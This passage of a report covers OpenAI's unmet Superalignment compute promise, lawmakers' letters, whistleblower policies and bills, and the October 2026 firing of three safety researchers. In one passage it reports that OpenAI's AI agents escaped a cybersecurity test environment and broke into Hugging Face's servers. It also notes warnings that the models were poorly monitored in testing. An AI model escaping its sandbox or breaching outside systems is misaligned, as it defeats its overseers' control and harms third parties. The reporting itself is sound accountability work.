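Two months before the senators wrote, Fortune reported that the team never received its share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more of the specialised chips that run AI models, although its total never came close to 20 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. Five of them said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Altman. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

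One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. With the invented figures above, it might have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or one or two units a year at first and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth year. On that last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in the ten months before disbanding it and not yet have broken the promise.

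Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported more detail in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that came from the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

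These figures do not prove that OpenAI missed every possible target. On the schedule of 5 units a year, a 2 percent share would have been enough if OpenAI's total compute had grown to 250 units. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI had adopted such a schedule. Murati's reported answer suggests that it had not, since someone following a plan would more likely have told Leike when the compute would arrive.

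#### Who was supposed to get the compute

Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had meant the compute from the start for safety work throughout the company, and not for a single team. Stein-Perlman at first accused OpenAI of rewriting history, because he and everyone he knew of had thought the promise was to the Superalignment team. He later corrected himself, noting that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem the team was founded to solve, which other teams could also work on. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team both the compute and a plan for when it would come.

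OpenAI has a reasonable defence on this point in its 2023 announcement, where it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added, "we expect many teams to contribute". When OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, it moved the remaining members to other parts of the company, where they could have continued the same research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for testing each new model closely to guide later safety work. If they were right, spreading the compute among several teams could have been better than reserving it for one. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to provide the full amount.

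Kwon was right that the compute did not belong to one team, but he also widened the purpose of the promise to include every kind of safety research, which the 2023 announcement does not support. In that announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. The promised compute was therefore for a new problem that the existing work did not cover. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet the target partly with tests it would have run anyway, including those for GPT-4o, and give much less to that new problem.

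Only figures could show whether OpenAI is keeping the promise on either reading. The senators asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment. Kwon answered that it did, and so avoided having to give one.

### The letter from Warren and Trahan

On 8 August, Warren and Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent Altman a letter following up on Kwon's reply. According to The Verge, which received the letter first, they asked how OpenAI was using its new hotline, including how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened as a result, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. These numbers would have been much more informative than the hotline's existence alone, although a low count would have been hard to interpret.

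Warren and Trahan's most important legal question was which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employment, severance or non-disclosure agreement. Kwon had relied on the handbook to show that staff could report to any government agency. The two lawmakers also requested every version of the handbook since January 2022, OpenAI's messages to staff in May and July 2024, and the documents it had updated.

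The senators also asked for a list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety procedures, and for a chart showing who could veto a release. Kwon had written that a Deployment Safety Board would approve the release of models above a certain capability threshold, and they asked what the threshold was. They cited Microsoft's unapproved test of an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India, the only concrete charge Newton had found in Kokotajlo's interview. Microsoft had first denied the test and then admitted it, which strengthens the charge.

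Unlike the Schatz letter, the two lawmakers' letter included questions about Altman's personal investments, which they valued at at least $2.8 billion. They noted that Altman had invested more than $1 million in the chip developer Rain AI, and that OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. In their view, an executive on both sides of such deals might have a stronger incentive to release products quickly. They asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and for information on any investigations by its audit committee. They also asked whether anyone had required Altman to sell investments or stay out of certain decisions.

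In their letter, Warren and Trahan mistakenly attributed Kokotajlo's statement about losing confidence in OpenAI to the Right to Warn letter, when he had written it to his own team. They also dated the SEC complaint to July instead of June. Neither mistake affects their questions. They asked OpenAI to answer by 22 August, but no answer has become public.

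## Protection for OpenAI employees in law and practice, August 2024 to December 2026

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, partly answering the senators' questions about protection for staff. Grassley and Schatz have since backed a federal whistleblower bill, and California has enacted a narrower law. The policy, the bill and the law mainly cover employees' warnings to the government or within the company. They barely address the issues in an October 2026 dispute over sensitive information and contact with outside experts, in which OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

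### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In the three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern later proved unsubstantiated. It also stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting or giving documents to the SEC or any other agency that enforces laws.

The policy offered less to people who were worried about dangerous but lawful decisions. Under AI safety, it listed only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An employee who simply thought OpenAI was launching a model too early had a concern about a business decision. OpenAI referred such concerns to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team the employee was worried about.

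OpenAI replaced this policy with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The examples include gaps in launch processes and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The complaints staff made in 2024 about the rushed testing of GPT-4o would clearly have met this definition.

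OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigate, and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team conducts a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety and security committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. This process is reasonable for questions of judgement on which informed people disagree, but an employee who thinks the decision was wrong may be told only that the right people made it.

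The 2026 policy is clearer than the 2024 version about reports to the government. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify OpenAI in advance. In the July 1 letter, the whistleblowers' lawyers had alleged that staff had to get OpenAI's consent, and therefore notify it, before reporting. OpenAI also added Congress to the list of outside authorities. The 2024 version mentioned only agencies that enforce laws, so it did not clearly cover someone who took a concern to Grassley's office, as the whistleblowers had done.

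The list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the public. OpenAI classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, along with the use of unapproved communication channels. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

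The main text of the policy does not mention whistleblower awards, although the lawyers had alleged in 2024 that OpenAI made employees waive them. Its definition of personnel also leaves out former employees, the people the exit papers had silenced. The European appendix includes former employees where the law requires it.

In the post introducing the new policy, OpenAI wrote that its agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. The post does not mention non-disparagement clauses or tender offers, so it leaves open whether OpenAI could still exclude a critic from a sale of equity.

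It is uncertain how much the 2024 letters contributed to these policies. The letter published by Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and reporting channels, and the October 2024 policy did so. However, OpenAI had cited a whistleblower policy in the press before the senators wrote, and no public evidence shows that they prompted it to publish one.

The causes of the 2026 revision are better documented. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, though it was partly judging OpenAI's response to its own advice. The revision also refers to California's new law, which took effect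 that month. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Anthropic had already taken similar steps.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The events of 2024 influenced federal legislation more directly. Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) names Schatz among the five senators who joined him. Grassley's office mentioned his letter to Altman when it announced the bill. The office of Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and the bill's other lead sponsor, wrote in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that AI companies' restrictive severance agreements and NDAs "create a chilling effect" on people who want to make disclosures to the federal government.

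In the text before U.S. Congress, a "covered individual" is a current or former employee or independent contractor. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, notes that AI companies rely on contractors for training and safety testing. These workers could report two kinds of problem:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI;
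- an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law in developing or deploying AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger standard in S. 1792 would fill much of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories had described. It would protect an employee who reported a danger, whether or not the company had misled its investors about it. According to Princeton CITP, the employee would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

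Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a security breach that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them. The federal law that uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard covers only government employees, and most states other than New York protect only reports of illegal conduct.

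#### Remedies and the ban on waivers

Workers could take their warnings to members or committees of Congress, to regulators and law enforcement agencies (including the Attorney General), or to a supervisor who could investigate or stop the problem. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and the worker had not caused the delay, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get their job back with their original seniority, double back pay with interest, and their legal costs.

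Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

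The bill addresses this problem by borrowing its burdens of proof from an air-safety law, as Legisletter notes. Under that law, a worker need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Under the bill, no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive a worker's rights, and companies could not force workers into arbitration first. An agreement like OpenAI's General Release therefore could not have removed an employee's protection for warning Congress about a dangerous model. The bill would have done less for Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, because it does not protect public statements. Double back pay is also a poor remedy for losing vested equity, which may be worth far more than the pay owed.

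#### Support, objections and progress in Congress

Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest current proposal but argue that it does not yet address all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. They want Congress to add protections from other federal whistleblower laws.

A company could object that the danger standard is too vague. Careful people can disagree about whether the same test results show a model is dangerous, and the bill could turn such disagreements into lawsuits up to ten years after the event. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This shows that courts can apply the standard, though they may find it harder to apply to predictions about a new technology than to familiar hazards.

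The bill might also affect companies that merely use AI. Its definition of an artificial system covers software that businesses build into their own operations, although it excludes common products such as word processors. Legisletter lists one organisation as lobbying on the bill, the software industry group BSA, but does not give BSA's position.

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter recorded no further action by early June 2026. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

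In August 2026, supporters still hoped for a vote on the amendment. By then, a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. It is unclear what happened to the amendment after August.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and gives some OpenAI employees enforceable rights, which the federal bill does not yet do. But it sets a much higher threshold for danger than the federal bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

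Many serious risks fall below that threshold. If an employee discovered that a model could help a criminal poison ten people, the danger might well be substantial and specific, but it would not be catastrophic in this sense. The employee would also have to estimate the scale of a disaster that had not happened, and might stay silent for fear of getting it wrong. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the Act itself. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI tells staff they can take either kind of report to the California Attorney General's hotline.

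Critics also object that late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an engineer in another department who came across the same danger might not, and an independent contractor would not.

OpenAI's own policy covers more people and more risks than SB 53, since it applies to all staff and contractors and to any risk of harm. However, OpenAI interprets the policy and can change it.

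### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let two outside groups examine its internal records for that investigation: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

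OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

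The researchers described what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.
- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

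On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking information to The Information for an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article damaged their efforts to persuade AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

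*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) gives another explanation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

#### The evidence on each side

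Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. Contact with a Redwood researcher was not necessarily improper either, since Redwood had taken part in the investigation. But an employer cannot check what its staff disclosed in messages that have disappeared, which could worry a company with valuable secrets even if nobody had leaked any.

The researchers' letter is also consistent with a good-faith disagreement. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and kept his managers informed. OpenAI may have disagreed with him about what was sensitive or who could approve the sharing. The researchers also write that he acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time", and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.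 If so, OpenAI may have punished conduct that it had tolerated a month earlier.

OpenAI could answer that its January policy had already classed unauthorised disclosures and the use of unapproved channels as misconduct. But the policy did not explain what staff could discuss with evaluators OpenAI had invited in. Korbak's case depends on what OpenAI had authorised, and the company has published nothing that would settle this. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

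In a memo OpenAI shared with the press, one of its research leaders "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports that the researchers feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and in November it named METR among the groups that would evaluate its models from inside the company.

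#### How the dispute differs from 2024

The 2024 controversy was about people who had left OpenAI, or were about to leave, and could lose vested equity if they criticised it. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who wanted to stay. All three criticised the company publicly within about a week, which would have been very risky under the old exit papers, so the May 2024 reforms may have made a real difference to former employees. Current employees can still lose their jobs, however, and the three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

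The disputed communications were also with outside experts rather than the government, so Rule 21F-17(a), which protects contact with the SEC, would not cover them. Neither OpenAI's policy nor S. 1792 includes independent evaluators among the people staff may tell. The Right to Warn signatories asked in 2024 for a way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, but no law or policy described here gives OpenAI's American staff a right to do so without the company's approval.

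S. 1792 might still help in a similar case if Congress passed it. If the researchers could show that warnings to their supervisors had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove, with more than a short oral explanation, that it would have fired them anyway.

#### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what each had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Specific answers about what the three had shared would be better evidence of whether OpenAI's account is accurate than anything yet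 published.

The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Staff had made a similar complaint about GPT-4o in 2024. According to Constantin, the lawmakers objected that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

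OpenAI had answered the earlier letter, which Casar and dozens of other members of Congress sent on 10 August. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the reply in September, and Casar called it "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered it.
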